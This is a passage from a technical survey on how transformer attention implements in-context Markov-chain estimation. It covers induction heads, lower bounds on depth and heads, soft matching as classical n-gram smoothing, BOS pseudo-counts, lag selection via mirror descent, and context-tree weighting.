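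A smaller base also lowers the scale, where the construction allows one. With weights that double (base 2), the lead for distinct tokens is $3/(4^k-1)$, which lowers the scale for k = 8 from 74 million to about 300,000. The one-head network requires base 3, so it uses one fewer head but needs a much larger scale.

Some growth in bits is unavoidable at fixed width. The vector at the last position must differ for each of the $S^k$ possible contexts, so d numbers of p bits need $dp \ge k\log_2 S$. For S = 10 and k = 8, that is only 27 bits spread over 63 numbers, far fewer than the construction uses. A deeper feedforward network could avoid the steep attention scale by extracting the tokens from the code one at a time and putting each in its own block. Matching would then have a lead of 1 again, but the width would grow with k.

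### Lower bounds on heads and layers

Rajaraman and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that a one-layer transformer with H heads and p-bit numbers can compute an order-2 count estimator, which they call a conditional 3-gram, to within 1/(3T) only if 2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3. This holds even with feedforward networks and layer normalisation. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that even copying the token after the most recent match in one layer, with only three symbols, requires Hdp to grow in proportion to T.

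For deeper networks, Rajaraman and colleagues prove bounds that hold only under certain assumptions. Their Theorem 6.5 concerns an attention-only network with $H_\ell$ heads in layer ℓ, where attention in every layer before the last depends on position alone. If

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k-2$$

then the attention in layer L cannot be an order-k induction head. Theorem 6.4 is the two-layer case, which excludes k − 3 or fewer heads in the first layer. Theorem 6.3 is the case of one head per layer, which excludes depths up to $1 + \log_2(k-2)$. The published version by Rajaraman and colleagues merges the three into one theorem.

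The product is the factor by which each position's window of tokens can grow across the layers. In a layer with H heads, each position keeps its own window and can collect H more of the same length, so the window grows by a factor of H + 1. A construction needs a window of k + 1 tokens. For k = 8, it can use one layer with eight heads, two layers with two heads each, or four layers with one head each, followed each time by the matching layer. The theorem requires the product to be at least k − 1, so the constructions are close to optimal under its assumptions. With one head per layer, they use at most one layer more than the bound requires.

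The proof uses a two-token alphabet, written as +1 and −1. Let x be the last k tokens of the prompt and y the k tokens before a candidate position. Attention that depends on position alone only forms fixed weighted sums, so the vectors entering the last layer are linear in the tokens, up to a constant. The score therefore has the form

$$z(x,y) = x^\top M y + m^\top x + c(y)$$

where c(y) collects everything that does not involve x. Each layer multiplies the largest possible rank of M by at most $H_\ell + 1$, so the rank of M cannot exceed the product in the theorem.

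For fixed y, the score is linear in x, with coefficients g = My + m. It is highest when each $x_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$. For the maximum to fall only at x = y, every $g_i$ must be non-zero and have the sign of $y_i$. If M has rank k − 2 or less, all the vectors g lie in a space of at most k − 1 dimensions, because m adds at most one. Some non-zero vector n is therefore perpendicular to all of them. If the signs of y match those of n, the dot product of n and g is the sum of the terms $|n_i||g_i|$, which is positive. But the dot product must also be zero, because n is perpendicular to g. This contradiction proves the theorem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove it with a longer argument about the corners of a convex set.

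### Testing the assumptions behind the bounds

The restriction to attention-only networks matters most, because the argument fails once layer normalisation is added. With two tokens A and B, a geometric code is a pair (q, 1 − q), where q is the share of the weight on A, so all the codes lie on a straight line. For a fixed query, any linear score is highest at one end of that line, so it can single out only "all A" or "all B". Dividing each code by its length moves the codes onto an arc of a circle, where the dot product of two codes is highest when they coincide, whatever their position on the arc. Normalisation is enough for the two-head network to avoid the bound, but the one-head network also needs ReLU to derive its query code.

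The evidence that attention in the early layers depends only on position is weaker. Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head attention-only model on an order-1 chain and averaged its first-layer attention over 100 sequences of 128 tokens. Almost all the weight fell on the previous token and varied little between sequences. For k = 2 and k = 3, they trained models with k heads in the first layer and found that some heads varied more with the input. They suggest that longer training would reduce this variation and expect the bounds to hold approximately when it is small, but they prove neither claim.

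None of these experiments tests the assumption in cases where the bound applies. For two layers, the theorem rules out a single head only when k ≥ 4, and all the models had at least k heads. A network with too few heads might learn attention that depends on the tokens. Its vectors would then no longer be linear in the tokens, and the rank argument would fail.

Proving a bound for two layers without this assumption would need a different method. The one-layer proofs divide the input between two people and show that a small transformer would let them solve a problem with less communication than the problem requires. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) explains why this is unlikely to work for two layers. For any division of the input bits into two equal halves, some small two-layer transformer can test whether the halves are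 identical. Two people who each hold one half would have to exchange about as many bits as a half contains to perform the same test, so no short exchange can simulate every such transformer.

The theorems also require the last layer to detect exact matches for every context. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that a network could compute the count estimator without such a detector, although all their constructions use one. A trained network could achieve a low loss without being right on every context. The proof guarantees failure only when the signs of y all match those of n or are all opposite, and this can be true of as few as two of the 16 binary contexts for k = 4.

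Their definition of an induction head also fixes a pair of positions and compares different prompts, whereas a softmax compares different positions in the same prompt. This difference matters less if the query contains only the last k tokens, because the score is then linear in y as well, and the same proof works with x and y exchanged.

### Must the width grow with the vocabulary?

One-hot blocks make the width proportional to S. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first-order construction would need 150,000 coordinates. *Birth of a Transformer* instead gives each token a random vector of length close to one. In d dimensions, the dot product of two such vectors is typically of order $1/\sqrt d$, so they are nearly perpendicular when d is large.

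Replacing the one-hot vector in each block with a random unit vector of 1,000 coordinates reduces the width from 150,000 to 3,000 and leaves the identity blocks in the score matrices unchanged. The dot product of two different tokens is then typically about 0.03, and the largest among the 1.25 billion pairs in a vocabulary of 50,000 is about 0.2. The lead of an exact match therefore falls from 1 to about 0.8, so at T = 1,000 the attention scale rises from 13.8 to about 17. The width needed to keep the dot products of different tokens below a fixed level grows only in proportion to the logarithm of S.

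This calculation assumes that the score matrix compares the stored vectors directly. *Birth of a Transformer* instead stores the matches as a sum of products, one per token, with a randomly remapped vector on one side of each product. Every other stored pair then adds a small error to each comparison, and these errors combine to about $\sqrt S/d$. For S = 50,000, this is about 0.22 at d = 1,000, where the largest of many such errors could hide a match, and about 0.06 at d = 4,000. The paper's first head also stores one pair of vectors for each position, so a longer sequence adds errors in the same way.

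Random vectors work better for copying than for counting. Suppose two tokens have each followed the current one half the time, and the network computes each token's probability as a dot product with that token's vector. Every unrelated token then gets an error of about 0.02, and about half of these errors are positive. A ReLU readout removes the negative errors, but with 50,000 tokens the positive ones add up to more than 400, although the probabilities should sum to 1. A softmax readout with a large scaling factor can suppress these errors when there is a single token to copy, but the same factor would distort the proportions in a count.

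Exact counting over the whole vocabulary requires a width that grows with S. The possible probability vectors fill a space of S − 1 dimensions, and a linear readout cannot produce more dimensions than it receives. Any network that reproduces the count estimator through a linear readout, with or without a final ReLU, therefore needs a width of at least S − 1. The same argument applies to a softmax readout if we use the logarithms of the probabilities. The first-order width of 3S is about three times this minimum, and the width of 6S + 3 is about six times it.

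Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can copy from the most recent match with a constant number of heads, constant width and O(log T) bits, provided the alphabet is no larger than the sequence length. Their model allows any computation within a position, so a final function can decode a token from a few precise numbers.

Placing the tokens at equal distances around a circle shows why a constant width needs more precision. Two coordinates are enough to give every token a different unit vector, and each vector has its highest dot product with itself. That dot product exceeds the one with a neighbouring token by $1 - \cos(2\pi/S)$, or about $2\pi^2/S^2$ for large S. With S = 10 and T = 1,000, the required attention scale is about 72. With S = 1,000 and the same T, it is about 700,000, compared with 13.8 for one-hot vectors.

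## Attention at finite strength: counting becomes smoothing

The attention scales in the last section had to be large for the networks to reproduce the count estimator almost exactly. On a short prompt, however, the count estimator predicts poorly, and a network that attends less sharply can do better.

### Why exact counting fails on short prompts

With a vocabulary of five tokens and k = 2, there are 25 possible contexts. A prompt of 32 tokens has 30 positions where a match could occur. If all contexts were equally common, the current one would have 1.2 earlier occurrences on average, and about 30 percent of prompts would have none. For k = 3, about 80 percent would have none.

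When the prompt contains a single match, the count estimator gives probability 1 to the token that followed it. If all rows of the transition table are equally likely beforehand, the actual next token differs from that one two times out of three, and the log loss is then infinite. Longer prompts make an infinite loss rarer but never rule it out, so the average loss is infinite at every length.

Classical n-gram models had the same problem with fixed training texts. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, use the word pair "burnish the" as an example. If it never occurs in the training text, plain counting gives it probability zero, and a speech recogniser cannot output it however clear the recording is. Smoothing methods move some probability from observed continuations to unobserved ones.

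### Two priors and their best predictors

The right amount and direction of smoothing depend on how the transition tables vary from prompt to prompt. D'Angelo and colleagues compare two priors (ways of drawing the table at random).

The independent prior draws each of the $S^k$ rows separately from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over probability vectors p, with density proportional to

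$$\prod_s p_s^{\alpha-1}$$

At α = 1 all vectors are equally likely, and a smaller α favours vectors that concentrate on a few tokens. Let N be the number of exact matches in the prompt, and N(s) the number followed by token s. These observations multiply the density by $\prod_s p_s^{N(s)}$, so the result is again a Dirichlet distribution, with α + N(s) in place of α. Its mean is the Bayes-optimal prediction, the one with the lowest expected log loss:

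$$\frac{N(s)+\alpha}{N+\alpha S}$$

The add-one rule is the case α = 1. The formula is exact for the setup of D'Angelo and colleagues because they draw the first k tokens uniformly. Edelman and colleagues draw the first token from the chain's long-run distribution, so the token carries a little information about the table that the formula doesn't use.

Under this prior, tokens that followed other contexts are irrelevant. If the current context is new, the best prediction is 1/S for every token.

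Real text doesn't behave this way. Chen and Goodman point out that the add-one rule gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither has occurred, although "the" is much more common. The hierarchical prior reflects this difference. It draws a base distribution, then a distribution for each one-token context centred on the base, then one for each two-token context centred on the distribution for its more recent token. Contexts that end in the same token therefore have similar rows, so a predictor can learn about a rare context from the others.

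MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, derived the resulting rule for first-order chains. If the parent distribution π is known, the best prediction is

$$\frac{N}{N+\eta}\,\hat p_k(s) + \frac{\eta}{N+\eta}\,\pi(s)$$

where η measures how closely rows follow their parent. For η = 5, the parent has a weight of 5/6 after one match and 1/10 after 45 matches. In practice the parent is unknown too, and a predictor has to estimate it from the same prompt. The full Bayes-optimal predictor then has no simple formula.

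### What the matching head computes at finite scale

In the construction with one copying head per lag, the matching head adds β to a position's score for each context token that agrees. Let $m_j$ be the number of agreeing tokens at position j. The softmax gives that position a weight proportional to $e^{\beta m_j}$, and the head averages the tokens it finds:

$$\hat p_\beta(s) = \frac{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{\beta m_j}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_j = s\}}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{\beta m_j}}$$

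D'Angelo and colleagues call this a soft context-matching estimator. If the lags have different scales, the exponent is the sum of $\beta_\ell$ over the lags that agree.

Each disagreement divides a position's weight by $e^\beta$, which is 148 at β = 5 but only 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0 the context has no effect, and the head returns the frequency of each token.

The formula assumes that the first layer still copies tokens exactly. If it doesn't, exact matches can get slightly different scores. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) studies a similar circuit for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to a local rule. Unequal weights among exact matches don't matter if the rule is deterministic, because all the matches have the same outcome. If the rule is random, the weights have to be equal to recover the right proportions of outcomes.

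### The same estimator as a mixture

The exponential weights have another reading. Write γ for $e^\beta - 1$. Then $e^{\beta m_j} = (1+\gamma)^{m_j}$, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term $\gamma^{|U|}$ for every set U of lags at which position j agrees with the context. Summing over positions gives

$$\hat p_\beta(s) = \frac{\sum_{U} \gamma^{|U|}\, n_U(s)}{\sum_{U} \gamma^{|U|}\, n_U}$$

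Here U runs over all subsets of the lags 1 to k, $n_U$ is the number of positions that agree at least at the lags in U, and $n_U(s)$ is the number of those that hold s. Each ratio $n_U(s)/n_U$ is a count estimator that conditions only on the tokens at the lags in U. The network's output is a weighted average of these $2^k$ estimators.

The earlier prompt A B C B A A B, with k = 2, shows the effect of β. The context is "A B", and its only full match is position 3, which holds C.

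| Tokens that must match | Positions | Prediction | Weight at β = 5 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | A 2/5, B 2/5, C 1/5 | 0.02% | 33.7% |
| the recent token | 3, 5 | A 1/2, C 1/2 | 1.3% | 23.2% |
| the older token | 3, 7 | B 1/2, C 1/2 | 1.3% | 23.2% |
| both | 3 | C 1 | 97.3% | 19.9% |

Averaging the four predictions gives the network's output:

| | A | B | C |
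|---|---|---|---|
| Order-2 count estimator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft matching, β = 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| Soft matching, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Add one to each count | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For this prompt, the output at β = 1 matches the add-one prediction to two decimal places, although the network has no explicit pseudo-counts. If the next token is A, the log loss is 1.4 at β = 1, 5.0 at β = 5, and infinite for the count estimator.

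### Comparison with Jelinek-Mercer interpolation

Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, from 1980, also averages count estimators of different orders:

$$P(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i\, \hat p_i(s), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The order-i term conditions on the last i tokens, and a separate sample of text determines the weights $\lambda_i$. D'Angelo and colleagues stress that the transformer's weights adapt to each prompt, because they depend on the counts $n_U$. When there are fewer full matches, shorter contexts get more weight.

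This departs less from classical practice than it seems to. Chen and Goodman use a single fixed weight per order only as a baseline. Their fuller versions group contexts by how often they occurred and fit a weight for each group. The transformer differs in that one number, γ, determines every weight.

For k = 1 the estimator can be compared directly with the rule of MacKay and Peto. Let n = T − 1 be the number of candidate positions and f(s) the frequency of s among them. The mixture formula becomes

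$$\hat p_\beta(s) = \frac{N(s) + (n/\gamma)\, f(s)}{N + n/\gamma}$$

This is their prediction with η = n/γ and f as the parent distribution. At a fixed attention scale, η therefore grows with prompt length. At β = 3, η is about 5 for 100 positions and about 52 for 1,000, so a scale that suits short prompts smooths long ones too much.

Using raw frequencies as the parent has a drawback that MacKay and Peto illustrate with a text full of the phrase "you see". The two words are equally frequent, but "see" nearly always follows "you", so after an unfamiliar word, "you" should be more likely than "see". A better parent depends on how many different contexts a word has followed. Kneser-Ney smoothing uses such counts, and Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, reports that it outperforms all the other techniques. No value of β makes the matching head use these counts, because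 the head gives every occurrence with the same overlap the same weight.

### Comparison with Katz back-off

Katz back-off uses the longest context for continuations that have occurred after it, and a shorter context only for those that have not. D'Angelo and colleagues describe Katz back-off as the limit of their estimator as β goes to infinity, but that limit resembles it only loosely.

Katz's method chooses between the longer and shorter context separately for each continuation. It discounts the counts of observed continuations and distributes the freed probability among the unobserved ones according to the shorter context. In the hard-attention limit, the network assigns zero probability to unobserved continuations if the context has even one match.

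The two methods also differ when the context is new. In the prompt C A B C B A A, the final pair "A A" has not occurred before. Positions 3 and 7, which hold B and A, match only its more recent token. Position 4, which holds C, matches only its older token. With equal scales, the three positions tie, so hard attention gives each token 1/3. Plain counting with the shorter context would give A and B 1/2 each. The network does the same if $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, because position 4 then scores lower than positions 3 and 7.

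Position 4 is a non-contiguous match, which neither Katz back-off nor the usual Jelinek-Mercer scheme uses. Some classical models, called skipping models, did use such matches. In Goodman's example, a model has seen "Show Stan a good time" but never "Show John a good time". Ordinary back-off drops "Show" before it drops the name, so it can't use the fact that both phrases begin with "Show". A skipping model ignores only the name.

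*A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams* (Pickhardt, Gottron and colleagues, 2014) describes the closest classical counterpart to the transformer's mixture, a model that interpolates over every pattern of gaps. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was 3.1 to 12.7 percent lower than that of modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, and 25.7 percent lower with only 736 KB of training text. Goodman was less impressed with skipping in five-word models and found the largest gain at around 10 million words. A prompt is far smaller than either data set, so partial matches matter more there, but gaps help only if the older tokens are informative by themselves.

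### How a BOS token adds pseudo-counts

At any scale, soft matching alone gives zero probability to a token that doesn't occur at any candidate position. Classical models avoid this by also mixing in the uniform distribution. A BOS token lets the transformer do the same.

D'Angelo and colleagues give BOS a fixed vector with 1/S in every coordinate. When the matching head compares a context token with this vector, each identity block contributes β/S, whichever token it is. The content score of BOS is therefore always kβ/S, and a positional number can raise or lower the total to any chosen value κ. The head also reads 1/S for every token at that position. Attention to BOS thus adds the same amount for each token:

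$$\hat p_{\beta,\kappa}(s) = \frac{e^\kappa/S + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_j=s\}}{e^\kappa + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}}$$

To add α to each count, set

$$\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha S)$$

Then $e^\kappa = \alpha S\,e^{k\beta}$, so BOS weighs as much as αS exact matches, spread evenly over the vocabulary. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{k\beta}$ and letting β grow removes the partial matches and leaves

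$$\frac{N(s)+\alpha}{N+\alpha S}$$

This is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the independent prior. In the example prompt, α = 1 and β = 5 already give C a probability of 0.498 and the other two tokens 0.251 each.

This kind of BOS token differs from the resting position in the first-order construction, which contributed a zero vector. It also provides only a uniform fallback, so for a new context, hard attention returns 1/S for every token and ignores the information that shorter contexts carry under the hierarchical prior. A network trained under that prior can therefore still benefit from attending to partial matches.

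### Choosing a scale without BOS

Without BOS, partial matches have to stand in for the pseudo-counts. Under the independent prior they contain no information about the current row, but tokens from many unrelated contexts are roughly uniform on average, so they serve as filler. D'Angelo and colleagues choose β so that the average contribution of partial matches to each token is about α:

$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{\left(1+\frac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\right)^{1/k}-1}\right)$$

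For S = 5, k = 2 and α = 1, this gives a scale of 1.6 at T = 32, 2.0 at T = 64 and 4.4 at T = 1,024. The scale rises with prompt length because the number of partial matches grows while the desired pseudo-count stays the same.

### The prediction experiments

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these estimators on order-2 chains with five tokens. The independent prior had α = 1, and the hierarchical prior had η = 5 at both levels. They compared three model families:

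- The constructed network had all its weights set by hand except the matching scales, which they either trained or set by the formula above.
- The trained disentangled transformer had the same architecture, but training adjusted all its weights.
- The standard two-layer transformer had a residual stream of width 64, layer normalisation, a feedforward network and learned embeddings.

Training ran for one million steps with 32 prompts per step, and the loss covered only the token after the prompt. When BOS was present, its embedding stayed fixed at the uniform vector. The error measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true next-token distributions, which is zero when the two are equal.

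Under the independent prior without BOS, the constructed network with β = 100 behaved like the count estimator and had a high error on short prompts. Setting β by the formula for each prompt length brought its error close to the Bayes-optimal predictor's, and the trained transformers did about as well. With BOS, even β = 100 gave nearly optimal predictions, and the trained transformers again matched this. The attention patterns agreed with the two explanations. The trained matching head spread some weight over partial matches without BOS, and put that weight on the BOS token when there was one.

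The experiments under the hierarchical prior used nine prompt lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens, with three random seeds. All three families had similar errors and clearly outperformed every fixed add-α rule. The constructed network reached this accuracy with only two trainable matching scales. It attended to full and partial matches even though BOS was available.

The hierarchical result is harder to interpret than the independent one. The comparison with add-α rules shows that falling back on shorter contexts helps, but not how close the models came to the optimum, because the Bayes-optimal predictor has no closed form. Add-α is also a weak baseline here because it ignores shorter contexts. Jelinek-Mercer or Kneser-Ney smoothing would have been a stronger baseline.

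Evidence from natural text is less direct. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B as it processed novels. In 107 heads, a one-token match raised attention at least threefold, and in 101 of those a longer match raised it by a further factor of at least 1.5. This fits soft matching, but the heads that attended to distant text did more than compare recent tokens. A rule that chose the earlier occurrence with the longest matching context agreed with them only about half the time.

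About 60 percent of Mistral's attention went to BOS and other "sink" tokens. Oskin describes the values at these tokens as innocuous, which suggests they are more a place for unneeded attention than a source of pseudo-counts.

### The optimal scale is unknown

The formula for β is approximate. Its derivation replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of averages and treats the number of partial matches as nearly constant. For k ≥ 2, it also assumes that all contexts are equally common and that positions are independent, which D'Angelo and colleagues call coarse.

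They leave open which parameters minimise the expected training loss under either prior. One case follows from their result. With BOS and the independent prior, the hard-attention limit is the Bayes-optimal predictor, so no finite scale can beat it. The best scales remain unproved for the independent prior without BOS and for the hierarchical prior.

Under the hierarchical prior, training made $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, so a match on the recent token counted for more than one on the older token. A plausible reason is that contexts with the same recent token also share a parent distribution. D'Angelo and colleagues offer this interpretation without proving that the optimal scales have this order. Similarly, Goodman found that the most recent word was by far the most important in skipping models of English.

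## When the relevant lag or context length must be inferred

The constructions so far estimate transition probabilities from the prompt, but their weights fix which earlier tokens matter, whether these are the last k tokens or the parents in a fixed graph. If a network must also infer from the prompt which tokens matter, it could still use the order-k count estimator, with k large enough to include every token that might matter. That works for long enough prompts, but a short prompt contains too few examples of each k-token context. A network that first infers which tokens matter can predict well from a much shorter prompt.

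### One unknown lag

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) fix the transition table π and vary the lag, rather than the other way round. Every sequence uses the same π, so the network can store it in its weights. Each sequence has its own hidden lag ℓ, chosen at random from a set $\mathcal L$ of candidates, and token i depends only on the token ℓ places back. A lag of 1 gives an ordinary Markov chain, and a lag of 2 gives two interleaved chains, one on the odd positions and one on the even positions.

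The best prediction averages over the candidate lags, weighting each by the probability that it would have produced the prompt:

$$p(s) = \sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L} w_\ell\,\pi(s\mid x_{T+1-\ell}), \qquad w_\ell \propto \prod_i \pi(x_i\mid x_{i-\ell})$$

As the prompt grows, the weights concentrate on the lag with the highest likelihood. The construction approximates this rule with three attention layers and no feedforward networks.

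**Layer 1** compares each token with its possible parents. The score from position i to position j is $\ln \pi(x_i\mid x_j)$, plus a large constant if i − j is a candidate lag and minus that constant otherwise. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so the attention weights are

$$\phi_{i,\ell} = \frac{\pi(x_i\mid x_{i-\ell})}{\sum_{r\in\mathcal L}\pi(x_i\mid x_{i-r})}$$

Here $\phi_{i,\ell}$ is lag ℓ's share of the credit for token i. Every position has a one-hot location code, so the coordinate for location i − ℓ in the head's output is $\phi_{i,\ell}$.

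**Layer 2** collects the shares from the whole prompt. A single head that averaged every position would mix up the lags, because $\phi_{10,2}$ and $\phi_{9,1}$ both sit in coordinate 8. For consecutive lags, the construction therefore uses as many heads as there are lags, and each head reads positions spaced that many apart. With lags 1, 2 and 3, at position 10, one head reads positions 10, 7 and 4, another reads 9 and 6, and the third reads 8 and 5.

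**Layer 3** considers only the positions T + 1 − ℓ, whose tokens would determine the next one under each lag. It scores each by the average share of its lag:

$$z_{T,\,T+1-\ell} = \frac{\beta}{T-\ell_{\max}}\sum_{i=\ell_{\max}+1}^{T}\phi_{i,\ell}$$

The final head, called the selective induction head, copies the tokens in proportion to the resulting attention weights, and the readout multiplies by π. In the limit of large β, the head copies only from the best lag. Unlike a matching head, it doesn't look for a repeated context.

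### Two candidate lags worked through

Suppose the vocabulary is A and B, the hidden lag is either 1 or 2, and each token repeats the one at that lag with probability 0.8. The prompt is A B A B B A B A.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | B | A | B | A |
| One place back | B | A | B | B | A | B |
| Two places back | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Share of lag 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
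| Share of lag 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average shares are 0.35 for lag 1 and 0.65 for lag 2. The third layer splits its attention between position 8, which holds A, and position 7, which holds B. At β = 10, position 7 receives 95 percent of the attention, and the network gives B a probability of 0.77. The exact calculation gives odds of 64 to 1 for lag 2 and a probability of 0.79 for B.

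With a fixed β, a longer prompt does not eliminate attention to the wrong lag, because each lag's score is an average that converges to a constant. In this example, if lag 2 is the true lag, its average share ends up 0.18 above that of lag 1. At β = 10, lag 1 then keeps about 14 percent of the attention however long the prompt is. In their experiments, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion set β to 100, which makes the attention to the wrong lag negligible.

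### Convergence to maximum likelihood

With hard attention, the network picks the maximum-likelihood lag in the long run if the true lag has the highest expected share. For two lags this has a short proof. Let p be the row of π for the token at the true lag and r the row for the token at the other one. The next token follows p, so the expected difference between the shares is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\frac{p(s)-r(s)}{p(s)+r(s)} = \frac12\sum_s\frac{(p(s)-r(s))^2}{p(s)+r(s)} \ge 0$$

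The equality holds because p and r both sum to one. The difference is zero only when the rows are identical, and then either row gives the same prediction.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion also prove the inequality when the tokens at the candidate lags are independent of each other. They leave the general case as a conjecture. In a numerical test with 12 candidate lags and 1,000 random transition tables, the true lag always had the highest expected share.

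The number of second-layer heads affects how much data the network uses. With one head and three consecutive lags, it uses only a third of the transitions. Gaps in the lag set complicate the construction, and the lags 1, 3 and 4 need four heads. But with two lags, a different third layer lets a single head use all the transitions. Trained single-head networks did better than the single-head construction on larger lag sets, so the construction isn't the most efficient design.

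### Mixtures of lags

In a mixture of lags, every token chooses its own lag. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, draw a vector of weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ for each sequence, uniformly from all probability vectors, and keep π fixed:

$$p(x_i = s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} w_\ell\,\pi(s\mid x_{i-\ell})$$

The network has to estimate the weights. The Bayes-optimal prediction uses their posterior mean, which has no closed form. Mirror descent approximates it by improving the weights in steps. Each step multiplies every weight by the exponential of its gradient, times a step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. Starting from equal weights, the gradient for lag ℓ is m times the sum of the shares $\phi_{i,\ell}$, so one step gives

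$$\hat w_\ell \propto \exp\Big(\eta\, m \sum_{i=m+1}^{T}\phi_{i,\ell}\Big)$$

This is the selective head's formula with $\beta = \eta\,m\,(T-m)$. The same computation selects a lag when $\beta$ is large and estimates a mixture when $\beta$ is moderate.

The construction again has three layers but needs only one head per layer. The first layer computes the shares as before and labels each value it moves with its lag, so the share of lag ℓ is stored in coordinate ℓ at every position. The second layer can then average the shares over all positions with a single head. The third layer turns the averages into attention weights over the last m tokens, and the readout applies π.

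The labels also reduce the width. For S = 5, T = 128 and m = 3 lags, the disentangled network for a single hidden lag ends with 2,128 coordinates because it stores locations, while the mixture network needs only 8S + 6m = 58. In the proposition for the mixture network, the predicted token is $x_T$, but the printed third-layer weights attend to the positions that determine $x_{T+1}$.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step with η = 1/(m + 1) agrees with the posterior mean to first order when the prompt contains little evidence. For the prompt above, this step size corresponds to β = 4.

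| Assumed source | Predictor | Weight on lag 2 | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden lag | Bayes-optimal | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| One hidden lag | Three layers, β = 10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Mixture | Bayes-optimal | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mixture | One step, β = 4 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Mixture | Maximum likelihood | 1 | 0.80 |

Maximum likelihood puts all the weight on lag 2 after only six transitions. Running mirror descent to convergence gives this overconfident answer, so stopping early is better. But on longer prompts, a single step does worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor, and a few more steps close most of the gap. Trained five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. Nobody has yet written down transformer weights that implement more than one step.

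### Contexts of varying length

In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of recent tokens needed to predict the next one depends on what those tokens are. With an alphabet of A, B and C, for example, the last token might suffice if it is B or C, but if it is A, the token before it matters too. The chain then has five contexts (B, C, AA, BA and CA) instead of the nine of a full order-2 chain. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) studies the case in which each prompt has its own set of contexts, each at most k tokens long, and its own transition probabilities, so the network must infer both.

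Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, solves this problem exactly. As *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) describes, it works from the longest contexts to the shortest. For each context c, it computes $P^e_c$, the probability of the tokens that followed c if a single unknown distribution produced them all. It then weighs this against splitting c by the next older token a:

$$P^w_c = \rho\,P^e_c + (1-\rho)\prod_{a}P^w_{ac}$$

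Here ρ is the prior probability that the context needs no further tokens. A context of length k cannot be extended, so $P^w_c = P^e_c$.

For the same prompt, A B A B B A B A, with k = 1, ρ = 1/2 and all distributions equally likely beforehand, the seven tokens after the first have probability 1/280 if they are treated as one group. If they are split by the preceding token, the three that follow A have probability 1/4 and the four that follow B have probability 1/20, so together they have probability 1/80. The tokens are 3.5 times as likely with the split, so the split gets a weight of 0.78. After the final A, add-one counting gives B a probability of 4/5 with the split and 5/9 without it, and the weighted average is 0.75.

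The tokens that followed B affected this weight even though the prompt ends in A. When attention mixes context lengths at a finite scale, the weights instead depend only on how many positions match.

For the transformer version, Zhou and colleagues rewrite the algorithm as a weighted average of smoothed count estimators of orders 0 to k. Their network has k + 2 layers:

- The first layer uses k copying heads to store the preceding tokens at each position.
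- The second layer has up to k + 1 matching heads, one for each context length, which collect the frequencies of the tokens that came next.
- The remaining k layers compute the weights, moving from the longest context to the shortest. Each uses S heads to gather results for the contexts that differ only in their oldest token.

Feedforward networks are essential to this design. Attention returns proportions, but the weights depend on counts, because 3 successes out of 3 are weaker evidence than 300 out of 300. The second layer therefore also records how often each token came before a matching context. Multiplying these proportions by the position number recovers the counts. In the example, 3/7 of the 7 positions are preceded by A, and B has a proportion of 1, so the count is 7 × 3/7 × 1 = 3.

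Trained networks needed fewer layers than the seven in the construction. Zhou and colleagues used a vocabulary of three tokens, contexts of up to five tokens and prompts of 1,536 tokens. One-layer models did little better than predicting from overall token frequencies. Two-layer models with eight heads per layer came close to context-tree weighting, and the small gains from extra depth levelled off at about four layers. Attention-only models did considerably worse, as did two-layer models with one head per layer. In an earlier experiment with a vocabulary of two tokens and contexts of up to 24, *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) found that large transformers matched the optimal predictor.

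To explain the two-layer results, Zhou and colleagues fixed the first two attention layers of their construction and trained only a feedforward network and a readout on top. This hybrid performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer but did worse when they withheld the counts. A feedforward network can apparently estimate good weights without the k layers that compute them exactly.

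### Is the extra depth necessary?

All three kinds of source are special cases of an order-k chain, so the two-layer constructions for fixed k, such as the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, predict them correctly once the prompt is long enough. Extra depth can therefore only improve predictions from shorter prompts.

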